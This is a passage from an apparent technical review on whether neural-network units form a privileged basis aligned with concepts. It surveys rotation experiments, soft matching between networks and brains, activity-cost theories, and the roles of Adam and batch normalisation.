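f(θ) = share of vectors d with (d · b(θ)) / |d| ≥ 0.9.

The beam has length 1, so vectors within about 26 degrees of it meet the condition. If activations cluster around the axes, the share of activations that meet the condition peaks whenever the beam passes an axis.

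In a network with 24 compressed units, the peaks appeared only after training, and they lined up with the axes of the activation function. Bird then examined a ten-unit network in three bases. The activation function's basis gave a clear signal, the ordinary unit basis gave only a small, irregular peak, and a random basis gave no signal. The ordinary unit axes are therefore special only because activation functions normally act along them.

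The clustering varied between planes. In some, the peaks contained about 90% of the images, while in many others they contained almost none. An axis close to 90% of all images does little to distinguish them, so a cluster around an axis does not necessarily represent a concept. Activations also did not always move towards the axes. When the function used an unusual arrangement of n + 1 directions spread evenly through n dimensions, the activations in the small networks lay as far from those directions as possible, although those in larger networks lay close to them.

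Bird also made a preliminary check for concepts by separating the photographs into their ten classes. One axis had strongly negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer, which Bird interprets as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. Other axes seemed to respond to vehicles or to eyes. These examples are hand-picked and their labels are subjective, and some axes showed no such pattern. The examples suggest that concepts can follow the activation function's axes when those axes move, but they don't provide a count to compare with the 80% drop.

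Moving the axes shows that the activation function influences where clusters form, but not whether they would form without special axes. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, addressed this with a version of tanh that has no axes at all:

σ(x) = tanh(|x|) x/|x|.

A version of tanh that does not single out the unit axes shortens a vector without changing its direction. For example, the point (3, 1) lies 18 degrees from the first axis and stays at that angle, whereas the ordinary tanh moves it to (0.995, 0.762), which lies at 37 degrees. The two functions differ only for points off the unit axes. Activations tended to form separate clusters around the axes with the ordinary tanh, but to remain continuous with the other version. A similar comparison with leaky ReLUs supported the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that the result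 depends on some other property of tanh.

*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) concludes more generally that individual neurons are a product of the chosen functions rather than inherent in a network. In a network with only functions that favor no axes, the numbered units would be one basis among infinitely many. It would also be a better control for the rotation experiment than ConvNeXt, because it could match an ordinary network in everything except the symmetry of its functions. If its units still matched more concepts than random mixtures did, something other than the activation function would have to be aligning them.

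## Whether separately trained networks share the same axes

Comparing two networks tests the unit basis without requiring a list of concepts. Suppose researchers train the same architecture twice, from different random starting weights. The numbering of units is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one network may have the same function as unit 203 in the other. If training tends to assign the same functions to single units, most units in one network should have a close counterpart in the other, and a random rotation of one network's unit basis should make the matches less close. If the units are an arbitrary set of axes, the rotation should make no difference.

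Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call these two possibilities the convergent basis hypothesis and the arbitrary basis hypothesis. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, two networks may still have learned the same things, because their activations could form the same cloud of points and differ only in its orientation relative to the unit axes. Many standard measures of similarity between networks ignore orientation, so they cannot distinguish the two hypotheses.

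### How to match units

The method takes each unit's activations on the same set of images and shifts and rescales them to have mean 0 and norm 1, so that the dot product of two units' activations is their correlation. If the two layers have the same number of units, the match score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

For example, suppose unit a₁ in one network has a correlation of 0.9 with unit b₁ in the other and 0.2 with b₂, while a₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with b₁ and 0.5 with b₂. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives an average correlation of 0.70, and the other pairing gives 0.40. The score is the higher average, 0.70. A looser rule that matches each unit to its most similar counterpart and allows duplicates gives 0.75, because both a₁ and a₂ match b₁.

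A one-to-one pairing is impossible if the layers have different sizes, so Khosla and Williams allow a unit to split its match among several others. With Nₓ units in one layer and Nᵧ in the other, the score is

s = max Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the rescaled activations of units i and j, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight of the match between them. No weight can be negative. The weights for each unit of the first layer must add up to 1/Nₓ, and those for each unit of the second to 1/Nᵧ. The *soft matching distance* d expresses the same result as a distance, with d² = 2(1 − s) for activations rescaled in this way.

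The constraint on weights prevents a large layer from perfectly matching every smaller layer whose units it contains. Suppose layers X and Y have three units each, and X's units are uncorrelated with Y's. Layer Z has six units, one copy of each unit in X and Y. If duplicates and leftovers are allowed, both X and Y match Z perfectly, which wrongly suggests that X and Y are alike. Under soft matching, each unit of X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The other half of the weight goes to the copies of Y's units, which are uncorrelated with X's, so X and Z get a score of 0.5.

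### Rotating one of the two networks

Khosla and Williams rotated one network by Q^α, the fractional rotation that Bau and colleagues used, left the other unchanged, and recalculated the match score as α rose from 0 to 1. They first tested two ResNet20s, small image networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. In both an early and a late convolutional layer, the match score was highest in the unit basis and declined gradually as the rotation grew.

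The decline also appeared between ResNet20 and VGG16, which have different architectures, and between a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and one trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Networks can therefore share axes without being trained on the same classes, although the photographs in the two datasets are similar.

The filters in AlexNet's first layer act directly on pixels, so a picture of a filter's weights shows what the unit detects. Many of the 64 filters in the version Khosla and Williams used are edge detectors. After a random rotation of the weights, hardly any edge detectors are visible.

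Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, measured the drop across the convolutional layers of four architectures. They trained pairs of networks from different starting weights, took each unit's activation at the centre of the image grid, and found the best one-to-one pairing before and after a full random rotation. Their published percentages are relative to the rotated score, which is why some exceed 100%. Converted to a share of the original score, the drops are:

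| Network | Training images | Smallest drop in any layer | Largest drop in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 6% | 34% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | −3% (a slight rise) | 26% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 5% | 39% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 2% | 26% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 9% | 67% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 3% | 64% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 18% | 45% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 30% | 47% |

These figures cannot be compared directly with the 80% drop in unique detectors. An average correlation has no cut-off that could exaggerate a difference, and it cannot fall to zero, because among hundreds of rotated units some will always resemble a given unit a little. In the table, rotation lowers the match in nearly every layer, but the size of the drop varies widely between layers.

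Kapoor and colleagues do not say whether they recorded activations before or after the ReLU. This could matter because Godfrey and colleagues found no drop in the share of concept detectors when they rotated the raw output of a convolution.

Shared axes do not seem to depend on class labels. Kapoor and colleagues also trained two ResNet50s on ImageNet photographs without labels, using a method that teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image. A random rotation lowered the average match between the two networks by about 15%.

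In vision transformers, by contrast, rotation made no measurable difference in any layer. For each layer, the researchers used the vector of a token that summarises the whole image. This vector is presumably part of the residual stream, where no activation function acts on individual coordinates, so we would expect this result from the symmetry argument.

### Matches with the brain

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to the brain in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They presented the work at a vision science conference. The full study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers networks for vision and hearing as well as sensory areas of the cortex. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that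 process the same sense.

Kapoor and colleagues compared functional MRI recordings from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Functional MRI records activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Matching single voxels between two people scored almost as high as the best rotation of one person's voxels onto the other's. In artificial networks, the best rotation scored clearly higher than matching single units. However, each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so the result concerns how the cortex groups its responses and may not hold for single neurons.

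Khosla and Williams also matched units to voxels and found that convolutional networks resembled the part of the visual cortex that supports object recognition more closely than vision transformers did. A linear fit, which can use any weighted sum of units, hardly distinguished the networks. The matching result agrees with the comparison between networks, where convolutional layers shared axes and vision transformers did not.

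### Why trained networks can match worse than untrained ones

Brown and colleagues came to the apparently opposite conclusion that networks do not converge to a unique basis. Like Khosla and Williams, they trained pairs of ResNet20s on CIFAR-10, but they used networks up to 32 times the standard width. They found the best one-to-one pairing of units and averaged the match across layers. Wider networks matched no better than narrow ones, and two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths.

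Both results can hold because the baselines differ. Brown and colleagues compare trained networks with untrained ones, both in the unit basis, while Khosla and Williams compare trained networks with the same networks after a rotation. If the match is 0.5 for untrained networks, 0.4 for trained ones and 0.3 for trained ones after a rotation, then training has lowered the match, but the trained units still match better than random mixtures of those units.

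Untrained networks can match this well because the match depends on how varied the units are, as well as on whether the networks share axes. Suppose a layer's activations vary along only two dimensions, such as the brightness and contrast of the image, and each of its 256 units responds to a random direction in that plane. A unit's closest counterpart in another layer of the same kind is on average less than one degree away, so their correlation is above 0.99. A rotation replaces the directions with other random directions in the same plane, and the match stays just as high.

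Suppose the activations vary equally along 256 dimensions. If the units respond to random directions, a unit in one network has a correlation of only about 0.18 with its best match among 256 units in the other. Training that makes units more varied could therefore lower the correlation between matched units even while it moves the two networks towards shared axes.

Kapoor and colleagues note that early convolutional layers are close to linear functions of the image even before training, and that networks already align well in those layers. In the ResNet50s trained on CIFAR-100, the highest match in any layer was 0.83 both before and after the rotation. A high match is therefore weak evidence of shared axes unless rotation lowers it.

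The drop under rotation should be compared with the drop in untrained networks, because a ReLU can cause one without any training. Suppose two untrained networks receive a single number z, which follows a bell curve around zero, and each network has one unit with a positive weight on z and one with a negative weight. Up to scale, the units are ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) in both networks, so the match, measured as the average correlation under the best pairing of units, is 1. If one network's units are then rotated by 45 degrees, they become proportional to |z| and −z. Their correlations with the other network's units are 0.52 and 0.86, so the match falls by 31%, to 0.69.

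To isolate the effect of training on the axes, one would subtract the untrained networks' drop from the trained networks' drop:

(trained, unit basis − trained, rotated) − (untrained, unit basis − untrained, rotated).

Khosla and Williams report scores for trained networks before and after rotation, and Brown and colleagues report scores for trained and untrained networks in the unit basis. Neither study reports scores for untrained networks after rotation, a control also missing from the 2017 experiment.

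Brown and colleagues weakened another argument for shared units. Earlier researchers had reordered the units of one network to match those of another, then averaged the two networks' weights. In very wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the error by less than 2 percentage points, which suggested that the networks were nearly the same apart from the order of their units. Brown and colleagues found that averaging raises the error less in wider networks even without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random. Wide networks tolerate noise well, so they can still perform well after averaging even if their units aren't similar.

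The axes of later layers seem to depend partly on what the early layers learned. Brown and colleagues trained a network, copied its first few blocks into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Copying just two blocks substantially raised the match between the two networks, both for ConvNeXts and for vision transformers. So the axes of vision transformers may vary between separate training runs, as Kapoor and colleagues found, but still be reproducible when the early layers are the same.

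### A small gap in language models

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) made the full comparison for language models, with trained and untrained networks before and after rotation. They studied the residual streams of 12 models from six families. They ran 627 sentences through a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and matched its coordinates with those of the 11 other models and of a second copy trained from different random weights.

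The method uses part of the sentences to match each coordinate in one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate in the other, then measures the correlation on held-out sentences. Negative correlations also count as matches, so reversing a coordinate's sign does not lower the score. This removes the one-sidedness that affects network dissection. Several coordinates can share the same match, which can make wide layers look similar to everything, but rotating a layer does not change its width, so this effect cannot favor the rotated layer.

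The average correlation was 0.27 in the unit basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. Before rounding, the drop was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), or about 8%. The correlation fell in all 12 comparisons, so the drop is not limited to one pair of architectures, but the comparisons are not independent because they all involve the same Pythia model. The two copies of Pythia matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their match by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

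De Varda and colleagues also excluded the first token of each sentence, and the last token if it was punctuation or a special marker. In most of the models, these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which would have inflated the results.

The gap is small enough to be consistent with most of what McCann reports about residual streams, which is that they differ between independently trained transformers by an essentially uniform random rotation. "Essentially" would then mean uniform except for a slight preference for the same coordinates. A gap this small might also have gone unnoticed in the vision transformers.

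De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gives the best match, starting from the unit basis and using gradient descent on part of the data. They tested the result on the rest. For every model, the best rotation scored far higher than the unit basis. They call the coordinates *partially canonical* because they match somewhat better than random ones but much worse than the best rotation. Since the rotation is fitted to the target, its score measures how much two models have in common when their orientation is free to change. The models share a good deal of information that is not aligned with their coordinates.

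De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to find out when the gap between the unit basis and a random rotation appears. The gap averaged 0.003 before training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after the final step (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.018). It grew in all five sizes, mostly after about 60 billion tokens.

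Shared axes seem to appear much later than shared geometry. Kapoor and colleagues used a score that allows any rotation to compare Pythia models, and found that alignment peaked at about 8 to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined slightly. In their image networks, the score nearly reached its final level within the first pass through the training images. This score cannot detect shared axes, so neither result shows when they appear.

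### What the language models imply for convolutional layers

Under the symmetry argument, there should be no gap in the residual stream before training, and de Varda and colleagues found almost none. The gap that appears later must therefore come largely from training. They suggest it may come from the Adam optimizer, or from units in the MLP layers whose selectivity carries over to the coordinates they write to.

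Training can therefore produce shared axes even where no activation function singles them out, and it may also contribute to the gap in convolutional layers. However, the gap need not start near zero in a layer with a ReLU, where an untrained network could already have a sizeable gap, as in the two-unit example. The cause may also be different, because Adam could not explain shared axes in convolutional networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

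The size of the effect also differs between networks. According to de Varda and colleagues, Khosla and colleagues (2026) found that the unit basis is much closer to the best rotation in convolutional networks and the sensory cortex than in language models. The ReLU could account for this, but the networks also differ in their data, task and training method. Rotating the MLP units and the residual stream of the same language model would give a cleaner comparison, since only the MLP units have an activation function of their own.

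### Recurring axes and human concepts

An axis may recur in many networks without matching a human concept. For example, two networks could both have a unit that responds to a texture people have no word for. Two networks could also each have detectors for 61 concepts but share few of those concepts. They would then score equally well on network dissection but match each other poorly.

Khosla and Williams thought most hidden units had no meaning that people could identify, and saw this as a reason to compare networks without using labels. Explanations of why axes recur need not involve human concepts either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), for example, derives shared axes from the constraints of the task. The matching results therefore support the idea that the unit basis is special, but they don't show that this is because of its meaning. For AlexNet, one could check whether the 99 conv5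 units labeled by network dissection have closer counterparts in a second network than the other 157 do.

De Varda and colleagues tested recurrence and meaning separately. For meaning, they replaced the second model with linguistic properties that people had defined, and found the single coordinate that correlated best with each. The gap between the unit basis and a random rotation was:

| Property | Gap in correlation | Models in which the unit basis scored higher |
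|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Membership of a category, such as insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of how people perceive a word's referent through the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of a word's emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The coordinates thus have a modest advantage for human concepts as well. Linear readouts of these properties also relied on fewer coordinates in the unit basis than after a random rotation. These results can be consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that residual-stream coordinates are no more interpretable than random directions. De Varda and colleagues score only the best coordinate for each property, so a few specialised coordinates could produce the advantage even if typical ones are no clearer than random mixtures.

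*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) analyzes 162 vision models and breaks down each model's similarities between objects into a small number of dimensions. Dimensions that reappeared in many models were easier to interpret than those specific to one model, and had more to do with conceptual properties of the images. However, the dimensions come from similarities between objects rather than from individual units, and the usual measures of similarity stay the same when a layer is rotated. Such an analysis could therefore find the same dimensions in a network whose individual units mean nothing.

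## Why training would align units with concepts

The symmetry of the ReLU makes the unit axes special but does not determine what each one represents. If training aligns units with concepts, that arrangement must be more efficient, more useful or easier to reach than the alternatives.

### Mixing factors costs activity

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, argue that a unit that mixes several input properties must be more active than units that represent them separately. The argument applies when activations cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, and training penalises mean squared activity. It comes from neuroscience, where firing rates cannot be negative and firing uses energy. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) uses the argument to explain why the brain has specialised cell types.

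Suppose a layer has to represent two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each uniform between 0 and 1. They might be the brightness of a scene and the share of it that grass covers. With one unit per factor, each unit has a mean squared activity of 1/3, so the total is 0.67. Now turn the code by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and r₂ = (e₂ − e₁)/√2.

A rotation preserves squared lengths, so the total mean squared activity is still 0.67. But r₂ is negative whenever e₁ is larger than e₂, and it can fall to −0.71. To keep it non-negative, the layer has to add 0.71 to every value of r₂. Since r₂ averages zero, the shift adds 0.71² = 0.5 to the mean squared activity, raising the total to 1.17. The two codes contain the same information, but the rotated one has 75% more mean squared activity.

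For a turn of θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the total is 2/3 + ½ sin 2θ. The total rises steeply near the unit axes, where a turn of 5 degrees increases it by 13%.

Whittington and colleagues prove a general version for linear codes, z = Me + b, where e contains the factors, M the mixing weights and b the shifts. The factors must be independent, with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The total variance of the units has a fixed value C, since otherwise the cheapest code would be to switch every unit off. With the smallest possible shifts, the mean squared activity is

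(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

Here j runs over the units, and k and l run over pairs of different factors. The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if each unit has a nonzero weight on at most one factor, so all the codes with the lowest total represent different factors in different units. In the example, after subtracting the mean of each factor, a is 1/2, σ² is 1/12 and C is 1/6. The first term is 0.67, and the second is 0 for the original code and 0.5 after the 45-degree rotation.

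A second theorem covers layers that receive only mixtures of the factors and must reproduce those mixtures through a linear readout. It assumes that the mixing is a rotation, possibly into a larger space and with uniform scaling, and that the squared readout weights sum to a fixed value. In the optimal linear codes, each unit again encodes at most one factor.

To test this, Whittington and colleagues gave small networks a random rotation of six independent factors. Each factor came to have its own units when training penalised negative values, activity and weight size. Removing any one of these penalties produced units that mixed factors. In deep ReLU networks whose input was a non-linear function of the factors, only the later layers separated the factors.

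### Factors that occur together

Concepts in photographs are rarely independent. Wheels usually appear with cars, and lamps with ceilings. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that correlation matters less for modularity than whether the extreme combinations ever occur.

The shift needed to keep a unit's activity from going negative depends on the unit's lowest value. If two uncorrelated factors with mean 0 each fall as low as −1, separate units need a shift of 1 each, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the mean squared activity. If both factors are sometimes at −1 together, a single unit for their sum needs a shift of 2, which adds 4. If the sum never falls below −1.2 in the data, the shift adds only 1.44, so mixing the factors adds less activity than separating them.

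Dorrell and colleagues derive the exact condition, for any data set, under which the units of a linear autoencoder align with the factors in the data. It is sufficient for the data to include every combination of the factors' extreme values. For wheels and cars, this would require images with both, with neither, with a car whose wheels are hidden, and with a wheel but no car. These cases can be rare, because the theory requires perfect reconstruction of every example. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the very rarest cases did not affect the best code.

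The same pattern appeared in ReLU networks trained to report which of nine regions of an image contained a bright pixel and where in the region it was. Removing corner combinations from the training data made the units mixed. Correlations that left the corners in place had less effect, as did removing examples from the middle of the range.

The theory may also explain two recordings from rats that seem to conflict. In one experiment, which included periods when rewards were scattered at random, grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places, responded to position alone. In the other, where rewards stayed in fixed places, grid cells responded to a mixture of position and reward. Dorrell and colleagues found that in model networks, units for position and reward stayed separate as long as some rooms had random rewards, and mixed when none did.

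They also describe how a pure unit can appear mixed. One of their networks tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented a single object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would think the units for the third responded to a mixture of those two. The same error could occur in network dissection when a unit represents a concept that Broden does not include.

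### The theory and AlexNet

The activity theory is harder to apply to a layer like conv5. The published version of the second theorem did not require the code to be linear, and a later correction by Whittington and colleagues shows that without this condition the theorem is false. Their counterexample has two independent factors, uniform between −1 and 1, and forms the mixtures u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Four units then hold

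ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v).

Every unit depends on both factors, but the mean squared activity is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with equally large readout weights. No shift is necessary, because one unit represents the positive values of each mixture and another represents the negative values. Replacing u and v with the factors themselves, or with any other rotation of them, also gives 2/3. When units come in such pairs, penalizing activity doesn't favour any set of axes, and the argument for alignment in ReLU networks depends on the experiments.

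A related theorem avoids this problem. It allows any non-negative code but assumes that exactly one category is present at a time, as with the scene classes of Places205. If the categories are equally common and the total size of the readout weights is fixed, then in the code with the least activity, each unit responds to at most one category. For example, the activations (0.92, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.92) for two categories have the same total squared activity as (1, 0) and (0, 1), but they are closer together, so a readout needs larger weights to tell them apart. The sum of the squared weights is 4 instead of 2.

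However, the theorem covers only the categories that the next layer reads out. A network trained on Places205 has to output "kitchen", not "lamp". The theorem could explain a lamp detector in conv5 only if the weighted sums in fc6 had to extract lamps.

AlexNet's standard training also has no penalty on activity. It includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which may limit activity indirectly because smaller weights produce smaller activations. But in the experiments by Whittington and colleagues, a weight penalty was not enough without an activity penalty. Saving activity is therefore only a possible explanation for AlexNet, though it is a well-developed one for networks trained to save activity.

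### Whether specialised units help with the task

Separate units might also be useful in themselves. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on artificial data in 25 clusters. Each cluster had its own rule for computing the output from a different direction of the input. The networks did not receive the cluster labels, so they had to infer both which cluster an input came from and which rule applied.

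The researchers called a unit specialised if its weight vector lay almost entirely within the plane defined by one cluster's centre and predictive direction, with the cosine of the angle to the plane at least 0.9. They measured the share of the unit's squared activity that came from that cluster, which would be 4% if the unit responded equally to all 25 clusters.

| Activation function | Active units | Specialised, share of active units | Over half of activity from one cluster, share of specialised units |
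|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU, a ReLU multiplied by a second weighted sum | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU, a smooth relative of ReGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, almost no units counted as specialised. Training therefore aligned single units with clusters, although in the ReLU network only about one active unit in ten was both specialised and mainly active for its own cluster.

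This arrangement helps because a unit that is zero outside its own cluster can adjust predictions for that cluster without affecting the other 24. As the number of clusters grew, the networks increasingly outperformed a method that learns one set of predictive directions for all the data. Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that as the number of clusters increases, the number of examples such a method needs grows much faster than the number a network needs. Real photographs do not fall into 25 well-separated clusters, though, and a cluster that helps prediction may not be a concept people recognise.

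In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested for a similar advantage on photographs. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle CNNs, for 20 passes through the data. They trained each network both to classify images and to make the units of one layer either as similar as possible to those of a reference network or as different as possible, as measured by the soft matching score. In every layer, the networks trained to match the reference were significantly more accurate than those trained to differ from it, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that privileged axes help performance when a network has activation functions that break the rotational symmetry.

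But the two objectives may affect accuracy for other reasons. A network that copies a trained layer gets extra information about how to solve the task, which should help most when training is short. A network that must avoid matching the layer cannot simply rotate it, because rotated units still correlate with the originals. In the networks of Kapoor and colleagues, much of the match often remained after a random rotation. To lower the score further, a network has to lose information it shares with the reference, some of which is presumably useful for classification.

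Two controls would help separate these effects. Networks trained with neither objective would show whether matching raises accuracy or avoidance lowers it. Networks trained to avoid a randomly rotated copy of the reference layer would face a similar restriction, but on axes with no special role. If these networks lost just as much accuracy, the loss would come from avoidance itself rather than from giving up good axes. The abstract reporting the experiment mentions neither control.

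In a retraining test by Zhou and colleagues, rotating pool5 hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that later layers can use rotated units almost as easily as aligned ones. If alignment helps AlexNet, it probably helps with computing the layer itself, where the ReLU has to act along some set of axes. Khosla and colleagues report other benefits of the axes that brains and convolutional networks share, including fewer active neurons, lower wiring costs downstream, and better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

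### Hard tasks leave few alternatives

It would be easier to explain why one set of axes has an advantage if few other solutions existed. *Contravariance Theory*, by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, proves a result of this kind for pairs of networks. The paper calls two layers weakly aligned if a linear transformation and a shift turn one network's weighted sums into the other's, and strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from scale.

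If weak alignment holds both before a ReLU and in the weighted sums of the next layer, the first theorem guarantees a separate match for every unit that the network uses. A unit counts as used if its weighted sum crosses zero within the data and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight.

The proof relies on the kink that a ReLU produces where its input crosses zero. Suppose one network applies ReLUs to the sums z₁ and z₂, and another applies them to the same sums rotated by 45 degrees. The next layer then has kinks along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 in the first network, and along z₁ + z₂ = 0 and z₂ − z₁ = 0 in the second. No linear transformation of the outputs can move a kink from one line to another, so the two networks cannot also be weakly aligned in the next layer.

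The difficulty of the task determines how many units have to match. At least a fraction m/d of the units have a match, where m is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that architecture can reach a given loss, and d is the width of the layer. For example, if a task requires 100 used units in a layer of 256, at least 39% must match. A companion theorem extends the result to networks that are only approximately weakly aligned.

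Another theorem shows that weak alignment in just one late layer implies strong alignment in the layers before it. The theorem requires minimal networks, which have no redundant units, and it can fail for a set of weights that has probability zero. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are minimal enough and whether learning might lead to the exceptional weights, and both questions matter for AlexNet. Minimality rules out the spare units that let the networks of Theiss and colleagues compute the same function in different ways.

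For transformers, the theory predicts shared axes inside the MLP and attention parts but not in the residual stream. This fits the vision transformers in which Kapoor and colleagues found no effect of rotation.

Shared axes would match human concepts only if the task requires distinctions that people also make, and there are signs that it does. Zhou and colleagues dissected an AlexNet trained to colour black-and-white images and found almost no colour detectors. They also retrained an ImageNet network on Places365. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their best label, while others changed to suit the new task. A white-dog detector became a waterfall detector, and two other dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows. But the labels of random mixtures of units would presumably have changed too, so these results link the task to the concepts in a layer, not specifically to its axes.

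### The optimiser

The optimiser can also favour the unit axes, even if they offer no advantage. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Ordinary gradient descent steps in the opposite direction. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, the gradient becomes (5, 0), but the step is the same. Adam divides each component by a running estimate of its size, so its first step changes both weights by the same amount, in the direction (−1, −1). In the rotated coordinates, its first step is directly opposite the gradient, so Adam's step depends on the choice of axes.

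Elhage and colleagues looked for the source of the extreme coordinates in the residual stream by inserting fixed random rotations during training. In one model, they applied the same rotation wherever a layer wrote to the stream and undid it wherever a layer read from it. The extreme values then appeared in the coordinates that the layers used, but not in those of the stream. In another, every read and write had a different rotation, and the extreme values almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, so the extreme coordinates seem to be a side effect of training that the network doesn't need.

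In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same small language model twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with gradient descent.

More recent work supports the idea that coordinates affect training. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained two transformers that initially differed only by a rotation that leaves the loss unchanged, and found that they diverged under Adam from the first step. Zhang and colleagues found that rotating Adam's coordinates did more damage as the rotation covered more of the network, up to the whole network.

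Adam is therefore a good explanation for extreme coordinates in language models, and perhaps for the small gap that de Varda and colleagues saw grow during training. It does not explain the 80% drop well, because AlexNet's standard recipe uses gradient descent with momentum. That method does not itself favor the unit axes, but a ReLU makes the loss depend on them, so training can still favor them. Adam is also not enough to separate factors. Whittington and colleagues used it for all their networks, including those whose units stayed mixed because one of the penalties was missing.

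### Batch normalisation

If training aligns units with concepts, some changes to training should weaken the alignment. Batch normalisation may be one such change. When Zhou and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of the Places205 AlexNet, the number of unique detectors fell considerably, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

Their explanation, still a conjecture, is that batch normalisation evens out the scales of the units, which may let a network rotate its axes easily during training. This would affect concepts much as a random rotation does. But batch normalisation acts on each unit separately, as does the ReLU after it, so the layer is no more symmetric under rotation than before. ResNet and DenseNet also use batch normalisation, and both had more unique detectors than AlexNet in the same study, though they differ from it in many other ways.

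In an ordinary AlexNet, weight decay can reduce a unit's activity by shrinking its incoming weights. The activity theory also suggests that this indirect pressure may help to separate concepts. Batch normalisation would remove the pressure, because it cancels any change in the overall size of those weights.

Rotating both versions of the network would test whether batch normalisation changed the alignment. If it leaves the concepts in the layer but turns them away from the unit axes, a random rotation should reduce the number of detectors much less than in the ordinary AlexNet, and the two networks should have similar numbers afterwards. If the normalised network still loses most of its detectors, its units are still aligned, and the layer represents fewer of Broden's concepts.

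## Rotations that score better than the unit basis

The unit basis matches more concepts than a random rotation does, but a random rotation is a weak baseline, and some other rotation might match even more. Similarly, de Varda and colleagues found rotations that matched language models to each other far better than the models' original coordinates did. Doumanoglou and colleagues searched for such a rotation in four convolutional networks, without using labels.

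### Searching without labels

A small patch of a photograph usually shows one object and one colour out of many possible ones, so if the axes of a basis match concepts, each patch should activate only a few axes. Doumanoglou and colleagues reverse this reasoning and search for a basis in which each image location activates few axes, in the hope that those axes match concepts.

The directions w₁, w₂, … start as the unit axes. Gradient descent then turns them while keeping them at length 1 and at right angles to one another, so the result is always a rotation. For a location with activation vector x, direction i has the value

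yᵢ = σ((wᵢ · x − bᵢ)/Mᵢ),

where σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The direction fires if yᵢ is well above 0.5. The threshold bᵢ and the margin Mᵢ, which sets how gradually yᵢ rises around the threshold, are learned along with the directions.

Four penalties guide the search. The main one is the entropy, −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, where qᵢ is each direction's value divided by the sum of the values. It is low when a few directions have most of the total. With two directions, values of (0.9, 0.9) give an entropy of 1, and (0.9, 0.1) give 0.47.

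Values of (0.09, 0.01) also have an entropy of 0.47, although neither direction fires. A second penalty, −Σ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ, prevents this because it is 0.47 for (0.9, 0.1) but 3.79 for (0.09, 0.01). A third penalty applies to directions that fire at too few locations, since otherwise one direction could fire at every location and leave the rest unused. In a typical run with 512 directions, each had to fire at about 0.14% of locations to avoid this penalty. The last penalty favours wide margins.

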